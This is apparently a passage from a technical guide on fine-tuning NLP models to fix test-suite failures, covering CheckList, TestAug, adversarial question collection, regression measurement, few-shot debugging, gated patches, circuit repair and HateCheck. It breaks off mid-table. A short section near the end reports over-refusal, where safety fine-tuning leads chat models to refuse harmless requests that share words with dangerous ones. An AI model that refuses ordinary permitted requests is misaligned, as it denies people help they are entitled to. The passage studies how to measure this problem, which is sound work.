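Yang and colleagues don't report the mix of their pool or the sizes of their patch sets. The *TestAug* project page lists 3,275 GPT-3 cases for sentiment, 6,427 for paraphrase detection and 4,976 for inference, but not the size of the CheckList suite or the number of expanded cases. If the sample was drawn in proportion to the sizes of the suites, a much larger TestAug suite would have dominated it. The comparison between GPT-3's sentences and the expanded templates has the same problem, since a patch without GPT-3's sentences is tested on a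 set that contains them.

After the TestAug patch, ALBERT's failure rate on the CheckList cases in the paraphrase pool was low under any plausible mix of the two suites. It failed only 0.6% of the whole pool, so even if CheckList had supplied just a tenth of the cases, the failure rate on those could not have been above 6%. The pooled rate can't establish how much better TestAug data is than CheckList data on cases that resemble neither. Reporting each patch's failure rate on each suite separately would at least remove the effect of the mix.

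Yang and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the original task after patching. The error rate they give for that task is from before the patch. BERT's is 7.6%, for example, which matches the 92.43% accuracy that the *TestAug* code page gives for the unpatched model.

A high failure rate on unpatched models isn't enough to decide which suite to train on, either. On sentiment, the suite by Xing, Ma and colleagues has an average failure rate of 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for CheckList and 17.8% for TestAug. But that rate partly reflects how their tool selects cases. Five existing classifiers vote on each case, and the tool drops every case that all five get right. Two of the four models they then tested were among those five. The tool also adds cases from programs designed to cause errors.

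### People who try to fool the model

Another option is to pay people to write inputs that the current model gets wrong, which researchers call adversarial data collection. Its uses include hate speech, inference and reading tests. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment to test whether the extra effort gives better training data. In the experiment's task, a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage.

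One study randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the openings of Wikipedia articles. Workers earned a base of $0.75 per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

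For each target model, Kaushik and colleagues then made three training sets. The "fooled" set contains every question that fooled the model. The other two sets have the same number of questions for each passage as the "fooled" set. The "random" set contains questions from the same group of writers, whether or not the questions fooled the model, and the "standard" set contains questions from writers who saw no model. For BERT, each set has about 11,300 training questions.

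The model closest to a patch in this study was trained on one of these sets together with the original 23,100 questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Scores are unweighted averages, calculated separately for three adversarial test sets from an earlier project and for 12 public question sets on subjects such as news, trivia and biomedicine.

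| Added to the original questions | BERT, adversarial sets | BERT, public sets | RoBERTa, adversarial sets | RoBERTa, public sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 22.7 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Random questions from the same writers | 23.8 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Standard questions | 19.1 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on questions that fooled BERT improved both models on other people's adversarial questions, and by more than training on standard questions did. On the public sets, the questions that fooled BERT were the worst of the three additions and made RoBERTa perform worse than adding nothing. Accuracy on the original task never fell by more than 1.2 points, so a developer who checked only the original task and the adversarial sets would have missed the loss on the public sets.

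Models trained only on the new questions showed a similar pattern. RoBERTa scored higher on the adversarial sets when trained on the fooled set than on the standard set (32.8% against 24.3%), but lower on the public sets (38.0% against 43.9%). The clearest exception among the public sets was DROP, where training on the fooled set gave the higher score (34.1% against 24.4%). The people who wrote DROP's questions had also tried to beat a model, and the questions require reasoning with numbers.

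The random set did at least as well as the fooled set in every column of the table, which counts against training only on failures. One likely reason is that selecting failures distorts the mix of questions. Of the 1,130 questions in each held-out portion, 148 begin with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random set and only 50 in the fooled set. Wrong reference answers may be another reason. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong. Some errors must have remained, and they would have been concentrated among the apparent failures.

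Adversarial questions also cost more. Roughly 27% of attempts fooled BERT, so each successful question cost about $0.70 in pay, compared with $0.15 for a standard question. The experiment compared sets of equal size, but the money spent on the adversarial set would have bought nearly five times as many standard questions.

### Machine-written adversarial questions

A language model can expand a small adversarial set into a large one. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues started with AdversarialQA, 30,000 questions that people had written to defeat three models, the strongest of which was RoBERTa. One model selected likely answers in a passage, and BART, a text-generation model, generated a question for each answer.

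To compare question styles using equal amounts of data, they trained BART on different sets of human questions, used each version to generate about 87,600 new questions, and trained RoBERTa on those. The scores are again F1, which measures word overlap.

| Training questions for RoBERTa | Number | Ordinary questions (SQuAD) | Questions written to defeat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary | 87,599 | 86.3 | 26.7 |
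| Machine, imitating ordinary questions | 87,598 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| Machine, imitating adversarial questions | 87,598 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| Machine, imitating both | 87,598 | 84.7 | 28.8 |
| Human, ordinary and adversarial | 117,599 | 86.9 | 54.2 |

With the number of cases fixed, training on imitations of adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones raised the score on the hardest test by 11 points and lowered the score on ordinary questions by 2.5. But the imitations were a poor substitute for the human-written questions, which raised the score on the hardest test to 54.2. The adversarial imitations were also valid less often than the ordinary ones (77% compared with 90%), though these figures come from samples of only 30 questions.

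Bartolo and colleagues checked each question by running six question-answering models on it. They kept the question if at least five models gave the intended answer, changed its label if at least two agreed on a different answer, and discarded it if no two models agreed. Together with a filter for unlikely answers, this reduced one set from about 567,000 to 381,000 questions and raised the score on the hardest test from 32.8 to 45.9. The six models had already been trained to answer questions using other data, so part of the gain may come from that training rather than from the removal of errors.

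The final model was RoBERTa, trained first on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on all the human ones. It scored 58.0 on the hardest test set, while a model trained on the human data alone scored 53.1. In a new randomised test, people fooled it 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the human-data model. It also did better than that model on nine of the 12 public test sets.

The improvement on public sets need not contradict Kaushik and colleagues' result, because the two comparisons differ. Bartolo and colleagues kept all the ordinary questions and added many adversarial ones. They had no final model trained with the same number of extra ordinary questions, so the benefit could come from the adversarial style or simply from more training data.

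If fine-tuning makes the model harder to fool, each new failure found by human writers costs more. The writers in this test earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each question validated as fooling the model. A validated question costs about $1.64 when 17.6% of attempts succeed and about $2.77 when 8.8% do.

### Separating source, quantity and variety

Kaushik and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on the effect of the source, because it holds the passages and the number of questions fixed. The effect of quantity is harder to isolate. Bartolo and colleagues also trained a version with 1.5 million more synthetic questions, which made the synthetic set nearly six times as large, but the extra questions came from new passages, so variety changed along with quantity. This version scored no better on the hardest adversarial test (57.8 against 58.0), and people fooled it more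 often, 12.3% of the time. On CheckList's reading tests, the larger set improved on human data alone by 3.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the smaller set.

In the TestAug experiment, Yang and colleagues made ten passes through each patch set, so a set ten times as large also gave the model ten times as many updates. TestAug's individual cases don't seem to be harder. When Xing, Ma and colleagues ran unpatched models on both suites, the average failure rate for TestAug was slightly higher on sentiment but slightly lower on pairs of similar questions (15.9% against 17.8%). The number or variety of TestAug's cases therefore more likely explains its advantage than their difficulty does.

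Yang and colleagues measured variety using equal numbers of sentences from each suite. Self-BLEU is the average overlap in wording between each sentence and the others, so a lower score means more variety. They also counted distinct grammatical patterns, such as noun–verb–noun. The last column shows how much further TestAug data reduced the patched failure rate.

| Task | Self-BLEU, CheckList-style to TestAug | Grammatical patterns | Extra reduction in failures |
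|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.853 to 0.634 | 84 to 480 | 0.7–2.6 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.775 to 0.627 | 117 to 418 | 5.7–11.4 points |
| Inference | 0.454 to 0.430 | 116 to 210 | 0.3–7.1 points |

Sentiment gained the least for most models, though it should have gained the most if variety were the main cause. Three tasks are too few to rule variety out, especially when the test mix is unknown. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on 1,000 cases from ten templates and another on 1,000 cases from 200 templates, with the same number of updates and the same functionalities, and then measure both copies on a suite that supplied neither training set.

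Until there is a clean comparison for the task at hand, the choice depends mostly on what the developer can afford to write and check:

| Source | Main cost | Variety | Wrong or invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | About an hour for 5–7 templates | Low | Few, but one mistake spoils a whole template |
| Labeled text reworked by rules | Writing the rules | High | Readers disagreed with 14–19% of labels |
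| GPT-3 with seed cases | At least 200 hand labels for each test that needs a filter | Higher than the seeds | 0–53% before filtering |
| People trying to fool the model | About $0.70 per success against BERT | Free wording, but an uneven mix of questions | Known only from checks on a sample |
| Machine-written adversarial questions | A human adversarial set to imitate | Limited by the questions it imitates | About 23% before filtering |
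| Logged failures | Finding and labeling them | Close to real use | Depends on the labeling |

Nobody has to write failures that come from user logs, and they are worded the way users write. Finding them requires a signal, such as a user's correction, so the data leaves out mistakes that users don't notice. A set made up only of failures may also be as uneven as the set of questions that fooled BERT. The random set gave better results, which is a reason to label a random sample of the same traffic, including correct answers, and train on it along with the failures.

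## Fine-tuning on the failures without losing accuracy elsewhere

The training cases cover only a small part of what people use the model for, but fine-tuning on them also changes the model's answers to other inputs, because the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce all of its answers. Methods for limiting the damage either add training examples that preserve the old behaviour or restrict where the patch applies.

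### How a narrow fix changes other answers

Suppose a sentiment model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a sentence, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. "Love" has a weight of 2, "sad" has −1.5, and every other word has 0. The model wrongly rates "I didn't love the food" as positive, with a total of 2. Fine-tuning on this failure lowers the weights of all five words by the same amount. Lowering each by 0.5 brings the total to −0.5, which corrects the answer.

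The sentence "I love the sad ending" contains no negation, and the model used to get it right with a total of 0.5. But it shares "I", "love" and "the" with the training sentence, so its total is now −1.0 and the model rates it as negative.

Large networks share parameters among inputs in a less visible way, but the arithmetic is similar. After one small training step on a failed case x′, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on another input x changes by about

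−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(x′),

where η is the step size and ∇L is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. If the two directions agree, training on x′ also helps x. If they oppose each other, the loss on x rises, and nothing in the training prevents this unless x, or something like it, is in the training set.

### Counting the answers that break

Average accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose a model answers 9,200 of 10,000 test cases correctly, and a patch corrects 150 errors but introduces 120 new ones. Accuracy rises from 92.0% to 92.3%, but if each case is a request from a different user, 120 people now get a wrong answer where they used to get a right one.

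In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured such losses when one language model replaces another. They call each regression a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips, which is 1.2% in the example.

Replacing the standard version of BERT with a larger one for detecting duplicate questions raised accuracy from 90.76% to 91.11%, but 2.82% of the answers changed from right to wrong. On a test set of about 40,000 question pairs, that means roughly 1,130 new errors and 1,270 corrections. Even training the same model again with a different random seed changed 3.56% of answers from right to wrong on natural language inference. Some of the new errors after an update are therefore due to chance, and a developer can estimate how many by repeating the training with several seeds.

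*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make (the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate). This share is about 32% for the larger BERT on duplicate questions and 16% in the invented example (120 of 770 errors).

Negative flips can also cluster in a few functionalities. Xie and colleagues ran ten CheckList tests of 500 cases each on the two sizes of BERT. The smaller model passed every case in a synonym-replacement test, while five larger models with different seeds failed 77.0% on average. On one test that swaps active and passive sentences, the average failure rate rose from 0.1% to over 95%. A model tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, so an update can break a whole functionality while average accuracy rises.

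*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the same problem in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The five updates tested, within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted in the analysis, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports regressions in models that judge whether a document answers a search query, although small updates within a generation can be more stable.

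Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which correct answers the update would turn wrong, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No measure worked best in every case. They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. For one Gemma update, this caught 29.4% of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases there was no clear net gain, because the old model failed some requests that the new one answered correctly.

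These updates replace a whole model, so they probably change more answers than a small patch does, but the same comparison works for a patch. The developer saves the unpatched model's answers on the original task's test set, then lists every case that changes from right to wrong and every case that changes from wrong to right.

### Ten failures and the examples they break

Mixing the failures with original training data is the usual protection, and AdaTest uses equal amounts of both. But going through all the original data again is slow, and most of it was never at risk. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, developed a method that looks for the examples a patch actually breaks:

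1. Fine-tune the model on ten failures from one functionality until it gets all ten right.
2. Go through the original training data in random order and collect 20 examples that the unpatched model gets right and the patched model gets wrong.
3. Discard the patched model and go back to the original parameters.
4. Fine-tune on the ten failures and the 20 broken examples together until the model gets all 30 right.

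The 20 examples are negative flips in the training data. Restarting matters because the final model never receives the damaging first patch, which is used only to find the examples.

Malon and colleagues compared this method with four others that also need only a few failures. The simplest trains on the ten failures alone. Two others limit how far the parameters can move. With θ for the original parameters, θ′ for the patched ones and L(X′; θ′) for the loss on the ten failures, they solve

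minimise L(X′; θ′) subject to √(Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²) ≤ δ (the L2 limit), or

minimise L(X′; θ′) subject to |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ δ for every parameter i (the L∞ limit),

with δ = 0.1. The L2 limit covers the combined movement of BERT's 110 million parameters. The L∞ limit lets each of them move by 0.1 on its own, which is far more than a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning would do, so it probably had almost no effect.

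The last alternative limits changes in the model's answers. It adds a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

minimise L(X′; θ′) + λ Σₓ Σᵧ p(y|x) log[p(y|x) / p′(y|x)].

Here p and p′ are the probabilities that the original and patched models give to answer y for input x, and λ = 10 sets the strength of the penalty. The inputs x are random examples from the original training data. An input adds nothing if both models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the patched model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, that input adds 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23.

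Malon and colleagues tested the methods on 13 functionalities from CheckList and from HANS, a 2019 inference suite designed to expose models that rely on superficial rules. In the HANS "after if" cases, the model must recognise that a sentence like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran". CheckList's "opinion matters" cases require a sentiment model to give the writer's view more weight than other people's, as in "Some people hate this airline, but I love it".

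The table shows percent accuracy on cases outside the patch and on the original tasks, ordinary inference and film reviews. The times are for the "after if" patch.

| Method | New "after if" cases | Ordinary inference | New "opinion matters" cases | Film reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.0 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 92.5 | – |
| Ten failures alone | 100.0 | 81.3 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 11 seconds |
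| L2 limit | 99.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 91.5 | 15 seconds |
| L∞ limit | 100.0 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 91.5 | 16 seconds |
| KL penalty | 100.0 | 82.5 | 53.8 | 92.0 | 15 seconds |
| Ten failures and 20 broken examples | 100.0 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 88.5 | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining, failures mixed in once | 46.8 | 83.5 | 67.3 | 92.3 | 3.5 hours |
| Full retraining, half of each batch failures | 92.0 | 83.6 | 51.2 | 92.8 | 7 hours (estimated) |

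On the "after if" cases, every fast method fixed the failure almost completely, so the main difference was how much accuracy they lost on ordinary inference. Training on the ten failures alone lowered that accuracy by 2.5 points. Adding the 20 broken examples removed the loss, and finding them took less than three seconds. Malon and colleagues repeated this experiment with eight different samples of failures. With 10 or 20 failures, their method did significantly better on both measures than training on the failures alone, but five failures were too few for a reliable fix.

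The "opinion matters" results are much worse. All the fast methods trained until the model got every training case right, yet four of the five lowered accuracy on new cases of the same kind. The method with broken examples raised it to 77.7% but lowered accuracy on film reviews by four points, the largest loss in any of the 13 experiments. The results may be worse because these cases require comparing two opinions, which is hard to learn from ten examples, so the model learned something else that happened to fit them.

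Of the five fast methods, the one with broken examples had the best original-task accuracy for 11 of the 13 functionalities, including ties, and the best accuracy on new suite cases for six. The KL penalty was best on new suite cases more often, but best on the original task only once. Malon and colleagues suggest that it protects the original task less well because it samples random examples instead of the ones at risk.

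Xie and colleagues' distillation method for whole-model updates supports concentrating on broken examples. It trains the new model on its task and adds a KL penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities. The penalty applies only to training examples where the new model currently makes a negative flip. For the move to the larger BERT, this lowered the average negative flip rate on seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91% and raised average accuracy from 86.06% to 87.33%.

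The perfect scores on "after if" are weak evidence that the model understands "if", because all the cases have the same answer and the new ones come from the same templates as the ten failures. Malon and colleagues acknowledge that templates make their functionalities easier to learn. They measured only the patched functionality and the original task, so a patch could have broken other functionalities without anyone noticing.

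### How many failures to train on

Fine-tuning on more failures doesn't necessarily produce a better fix. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProbeLLM* with an automatic search for errors in recent language models. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes questions with checkable answers. The search alternates between new topics and variations on earlier questions, and searches more heavily where it finds more errors.

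They then used reinforcement learning to train two models on sets of different sizes, each a mixture of failures and questions the model had answered correctly. The model wrote eight answers to each question, GPT-5.2 judged them, and training made the correct ones more likely. Accuracy on error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then declined slightly. Scores on questions from five ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

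Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger sets contained many similar failures and pulled the model towards narrow patterns. If so, the limit depends on how varied the examples are, and 200 isn't a general rule. A developer can find the limit for a particular patch by training on more and more examples and stopping when held-out accuracy no longer improves.

The stable benchmark scores are encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show why they held steady. The reason may be that the training mixture included correctly answered questions, or that the model learned from its own answers. Xing and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems support the second explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on written proofs lowered one model's overall accuracy, while a method based on its own solutions raised it.

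The error-prone test questions also came from ProbeLLM, so the gains may not carry over to another suite. Human reviewers rated about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers as correct, so some of the apparent failures were probably right answers.

### Patches that apply only under a condition

Another approach changes the model's normal answer only when a stated condition holds. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) let developers write corrections such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The correction should apply to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb", but not to a sentence about the authorities finding an actual bomb at a restaurant.

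Their system has two extra parts. A gate estimates the probability g(x, c) that condition c is true of input x, and an interpreter produces a new answer I(x, q) from the input and the consequence q. The final answer combines this with the original model's answer f(x):

Fix(x) = g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x).

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 20% probability of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate assigns a 90% probability that the condition holds. The combined probability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. If the gate assigns only a 1% probability that the condition holds for the sentence about the authorities, the original answer hardly changes. With several patches, the system uses the one whose condition is most likely to hold.

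Murty and colleagues trained both parts once, on artificial examples, before writing the patches they wanted to test. In many of these examples they replaced important words with made-up ones like "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the system could find the right answer only by using the patch. Developers could then add, edit or remove patches without further training.

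They tested the system on restaurant reviews with slang such as "bomb" and "dope". A control set used the same words in their ordinary senses, so a model that had learned to always read "bomb" as praise would fail it.

| Method | Slang reviews | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Search-and-replace rules | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patch text added to the input | 85.2% | 70.1% |
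| Gated patches | 93.2% | 100.0% |

Fine-tuning needed only 16 labeled reviews to match the gated patches on slang. But accuracy on the control set dropped considerably as the number of reviews grew, and the results varied widely between runs. The likely cause is that the model learned a shortcut, such as treating every "bomb" as praise.

How well a gate works depends on how accurately it detects its condition. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether a text says that two people are married. Seven patches together raised the model's F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. F1 here combines the share of marriages the model found with the share of its "married" answers that were right. But six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, in one case to 49.4. The gate often ranked the conditions correctly but was wrong about whether any of them held. When the patches changed an answer,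 the chosen condition was true only 42.9% of the time.

The system also gets slower as patches are added, and it can't combine two patches for one input. Murty and colleagues used T5, a 2019 language model that often misapplied a patch added directly to its input. Current models follow written instructions much better, so a developer today would probably try adding an instruction to the input first. The control set is still useful, because a model can also apply an instruction too broadly.

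### Repairs confined to a small part of the model

A developer can also restrict the patch to a small share of the parameters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for a "circuit", a small set of parameters that seems to contribute to a group of failures, and train only that. They search the model's MLP layers, which transform the internal representation of each word separately. Each row of numbers in these layers produces one value, and the method can switch a row off by setting its value to zero. It works in four stages:

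1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong and questions that it gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrects the wrong solutions with as few changes as possible.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and learn which rows to switch off so that the failures become correct and the good answers survive. The search first uses the corrected solutions, then reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.
3. Switch rows back on if the results stay nearly the same without their removal.
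4. Switch on the rest as well, and fine-tune only those rows on the corrected solutions.

For a mixed set of errors on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the circuits contained about 1.5% of the rows in the MLP layers. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the method with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The last column shows the average score on eight benchmarks of other subjects and skills.

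| Model | Method | GSM8K | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No patch | 80% | 66.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 88% | 66.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | RESCUE | 91% | 66.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No patch | 73% | 62.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 50% | 56.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RESCUE | 77% | 61.25% |

RESCUE's advantage is large only for Llama, where LoRA made the model much worse at the task it was supposed to repair, so LoRA's training settings may have been poor. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones of the same size by switching the rows off, but they didn't fine-tune the random circuits. The results therefore don't establish whether scores on the other benchmarks held up because the method found the right rows or because it changed so few.

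Some of the gain on GSM8K may also not come from repairing mathematical errors. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repaired Qwen3-8B on medical questions instead, its GSM8K score rose from 80% to 86%, more than half the gain from the mathematics repair. Both kinds of training may have taught the model something general, such as giving its final answer in the expected form.

The medical repair barely improved accuracy beyond the collected failures. On the repair sets, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 78.5% and Llama's from 0% to 81.0%, but three quarters of the cases in each set had been used for training. On the public benchmark for the same kind of medical question, Qwen3-8B went from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%.

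Liu, Yu and colleagues then repaired five kinds of mathematical error one after another, starting each repair from the model produced by the previous one. Each kind had a set of 100 questions with the same solution steps but different names, numbers and settings. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8%, and Llama's from 19.6% to 92.6%. Accuracy on a set that had already been repaired never fell by more than eight points in a later stage. These scores also include the training cases, which made up 80% of each set in this experiment.

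The table gives the benchmark results after all five repairs.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80% | 80% | 73% | 76% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 75% | 75% | 48% | 42% |
| Eight other benchmarks, average | 66.63% | 66.25% | 62.38% | 60.38% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B corrected hundreds of collected failures but did not improve on GSM8K. Although its average on the other benchmarks barely changed, it lost four points on multi-step arithmetic and three on statistics, and gained two each on school mathematics and everyday reasoning. Llama lost more, including six points on multi-step arithmetic.

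A separate experiment suggests that the circuits depend partly on wording. Liu, Yu and colleagues reworded the questions without changing the mathematics, then switched off the circuits they had found with the original wording. For one kind of error in Qwen3-8B, losing track of changing quantities, switching off the circuit had raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original questions, but it raised accuracy only from 17% to 25% on the reworded ones. Llama's circuits carried over better. Switching them off raised accuracy on the reworded questions by an average of 46 points, compared with 15 for Qwen3-8B.

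### Refusing harmless requests

A patch can cause problems that don't show up in accuracy on the original task. For example, developers often fine-tune chat models to refuse dangerous requests. If most of the training requests that mention killing or bombs call for a refusal, the model may learn to react to the words and refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. A suite made up only of dangerous requests can't detect this over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

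Even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests can matter, because harmless requests are far more common than dangerous ones. In an invented example, a service receives 100 dangerous requests a day and 5,000 harmless ones that sound similar. A patch raises the refusal rate from 90% to 98% for the dangerous requests and from 2% to 6% for the harmless ones. The service then refuses eight more dangerous requests a day and 200 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the eight could do, but the developer can judge this only after measuring both refusal rates. The test set therefore needs harmless requests that share words and phrasing with the dangerous ones, and the training set needs different examples of the same kind, with helpful answers.

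## Testing kinds of failure that the patch never saw

A suite covers only the abilities its authors thought of. For example, CheckList's sentiment suite checks that changing a person's name doesn't change the answer, but Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that it has no such test for the names of organisations. Nobody can measure a patch's effect on abilities that have no tests, but a developer can leave some of the existing tests out of the patch and see how the patched model does on them.

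### Leaving out one part at a time

The procedure is a form of cross-validation:

1. Choose one functionality and remove all its cases from the training data.
2. Fine-tune the unpatched model on the rest of the suite.
3. Measure the pass rate on the functionality that was left out.
4. Go back to the unpatched model and repeat with the next functionality, until each has had a turn.

Comparing the average of these pass rates with the unpatched model's average on the same cases gives an estimate of how well the patch works on functionalities left out of fine-tuning.

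Leaving out a whole functionality class is usually a harder test than leaving out one functionality. A model trained without negated praise can still learn something about "not" from negated complaints, but it learns nothing about negation from the suite if the developer leaves out the whole negation class. The developer can also leave out one of CheckList's three test types, for example by training only on invariance and directional expectation tests and then testing the model on minimum functionality tests.

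All this takes many training runs, and it tests the training method rather than the patch that ships. A developer would normally train that patch on the whole suite, leaving no part of the suite to test it on.

### HateCheck: groups transfer, classes don't

Luz de Araujo and Roth used this procedure in their 2022 study of HateCheck, which has 3,728 short texts covering 29 functionalities in 11 classes. Eighteen functionalities are kinds of hate speech, such as threats. The other 11 functionalities are kinds of harmless text that look similar, like "No [group] deserves to die." Many of the texts name one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, so the researchers could also leave out one group at a time.

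The starting models were two copies of BERT, one trained on about 25,000 labeled tweets and the other on a different collection of about 100,000. Each model needed 47 different training sets, each of which left out one functionality (29 sets), one class (11 sets) or one group (seven sets).

The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the exact numbers, so the table shows the direction of each change and its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if fine-tuning had no effect.

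| Test data | Change after fine-tuning on HateCheck | p, smaller tweet collection | p, larger tweet collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out groups | Rose the most | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Left-out functionalities | Rose | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Left-out classes | Fell slightly | 0.723 | 0.174 |
| Ordinary tweets | Fell | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The drop on left-out classes is small enough to be chance, so it seems fair to say that fine-tuning didn't help there, but the drop on ordinary tweets is not chance. Scores on ordinary tweets are macro F1, which gives the rare hateful tweets as much weight as the harmless ones. The two models started at only 69.7% and 71.7%.

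Held-out groups were the easiest test because the same templates produce the cases for all seven groups. A model trained on "I hate [group]" with six groups only has to handle a new word in a familiar sentence. Each functionality has its own templates, so a held-out functionality brings new sentences, although the training data may include similar ones from other functionalities in its class. Holding out a whole class removes those similar sentences too.

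The gain on left-out functionalities may also come partly from a shortcut. All of HateCheck's misspelled texts are hateful, including 173 with spaces between the letters. A model that learns "odd spelling means hate" from four kinds of misspelling will do well on the fifth, and no split of the suite can reveal the mistake. It showed up on real tweets, including one that asked for a scholarship and had spaces between the letters of some words. Fine-tuning lowered the model's probability that this tweet was harmless from 98.5% to 1.4%.

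Two other details make the suite scores less impressive. Luz de Araujo and Roth included half of the left-out cases in the data they used to choose training settings, which would tend to inflate the results on left-out parts. Also, a copy of BERT trained only on HateCheck did about as well on new cases of the trained functionalities as copies trained on tweets first, but much worse on tweets. A model can evidently learn to pass most of HateCheck without being very useful as a hate speech detector.

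### BELUGA's losses and schedules

The HateCheck study covered one task, and every test case had a label. In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended the procedure with BELUGA (Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis), which they applied to CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, again using BERT.

Invariance and directional tests don't normally come with right answers, so BELUGA needs a different training loss for each type of test. For a minimum functionality test it uses the ordinary loss, which is small when the model gives the labeled answer a high probability. For an invariance test, let p₀(k) be the probability of answer k on the original input and pᵢ(k) the probability on an altered version. The loss is

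−Σₖ p₀(k) log pᵢ(k).

If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the altered version, the loss is about 0.55. Giving the same probabilities on the altered version as on the original would lower it to 0.33. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of the same answer both times, whether or not that answer is right.

For a directional test, the loss is −log(1 − ε), where ε is the amount by which a probability moves in the forbidden direction. If adding an insult raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7, ε is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.22. If the probability stays the same or falls, the loss is zero.

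The sentiment model learned very little from the directional tests. Its average confidence on the suite was already 0.97, which left little room to fail tests where confidence must not rise, and the loss was close to zero from the start. The duplicate-question suite doesn't have this problem because its directional tests have right answers. Changing the city in one of two matching questions makes them different questions, so BELUGA treats these cases like labeled ones.

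Luz de Araujo and Roth compared four training schedules:

- **Original only:** the unpatched model, trained on the original task's data.
- **Original, then suite:** the usual patch, which continues training on suite cases alone.
- **Mixed:** one round of training on original data and suite cases together.
- **Original, then mixed:** the unpatched model continues training on the mixture.

### Getting the pass rate back out of G

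BELUGA's main score, G, combines the average pass rate s with the original-task score a:

G = 2sa / (s + a).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that passes 100% of the suite and gets 4% on its original task has a G of about 8, where an ordinary average would give it 52. That is sensible for ranking models, but it hides which of the two numbers changed. Rearranging the formula recovers the pass rate:

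s = Ga / (2a − G).

The unpatched sentiment model has a G of 72.94 and 91.74% accuracy on film reviews, so its pass rate is 72.94 × 91.74 / (183.48 − 72.94), or about 61%. The table also gives the pass rate for the usual patch, calculated the same way from its G and its 82.34% accuracy on film reviews.

| Sentiment suite | G | Pass rate |
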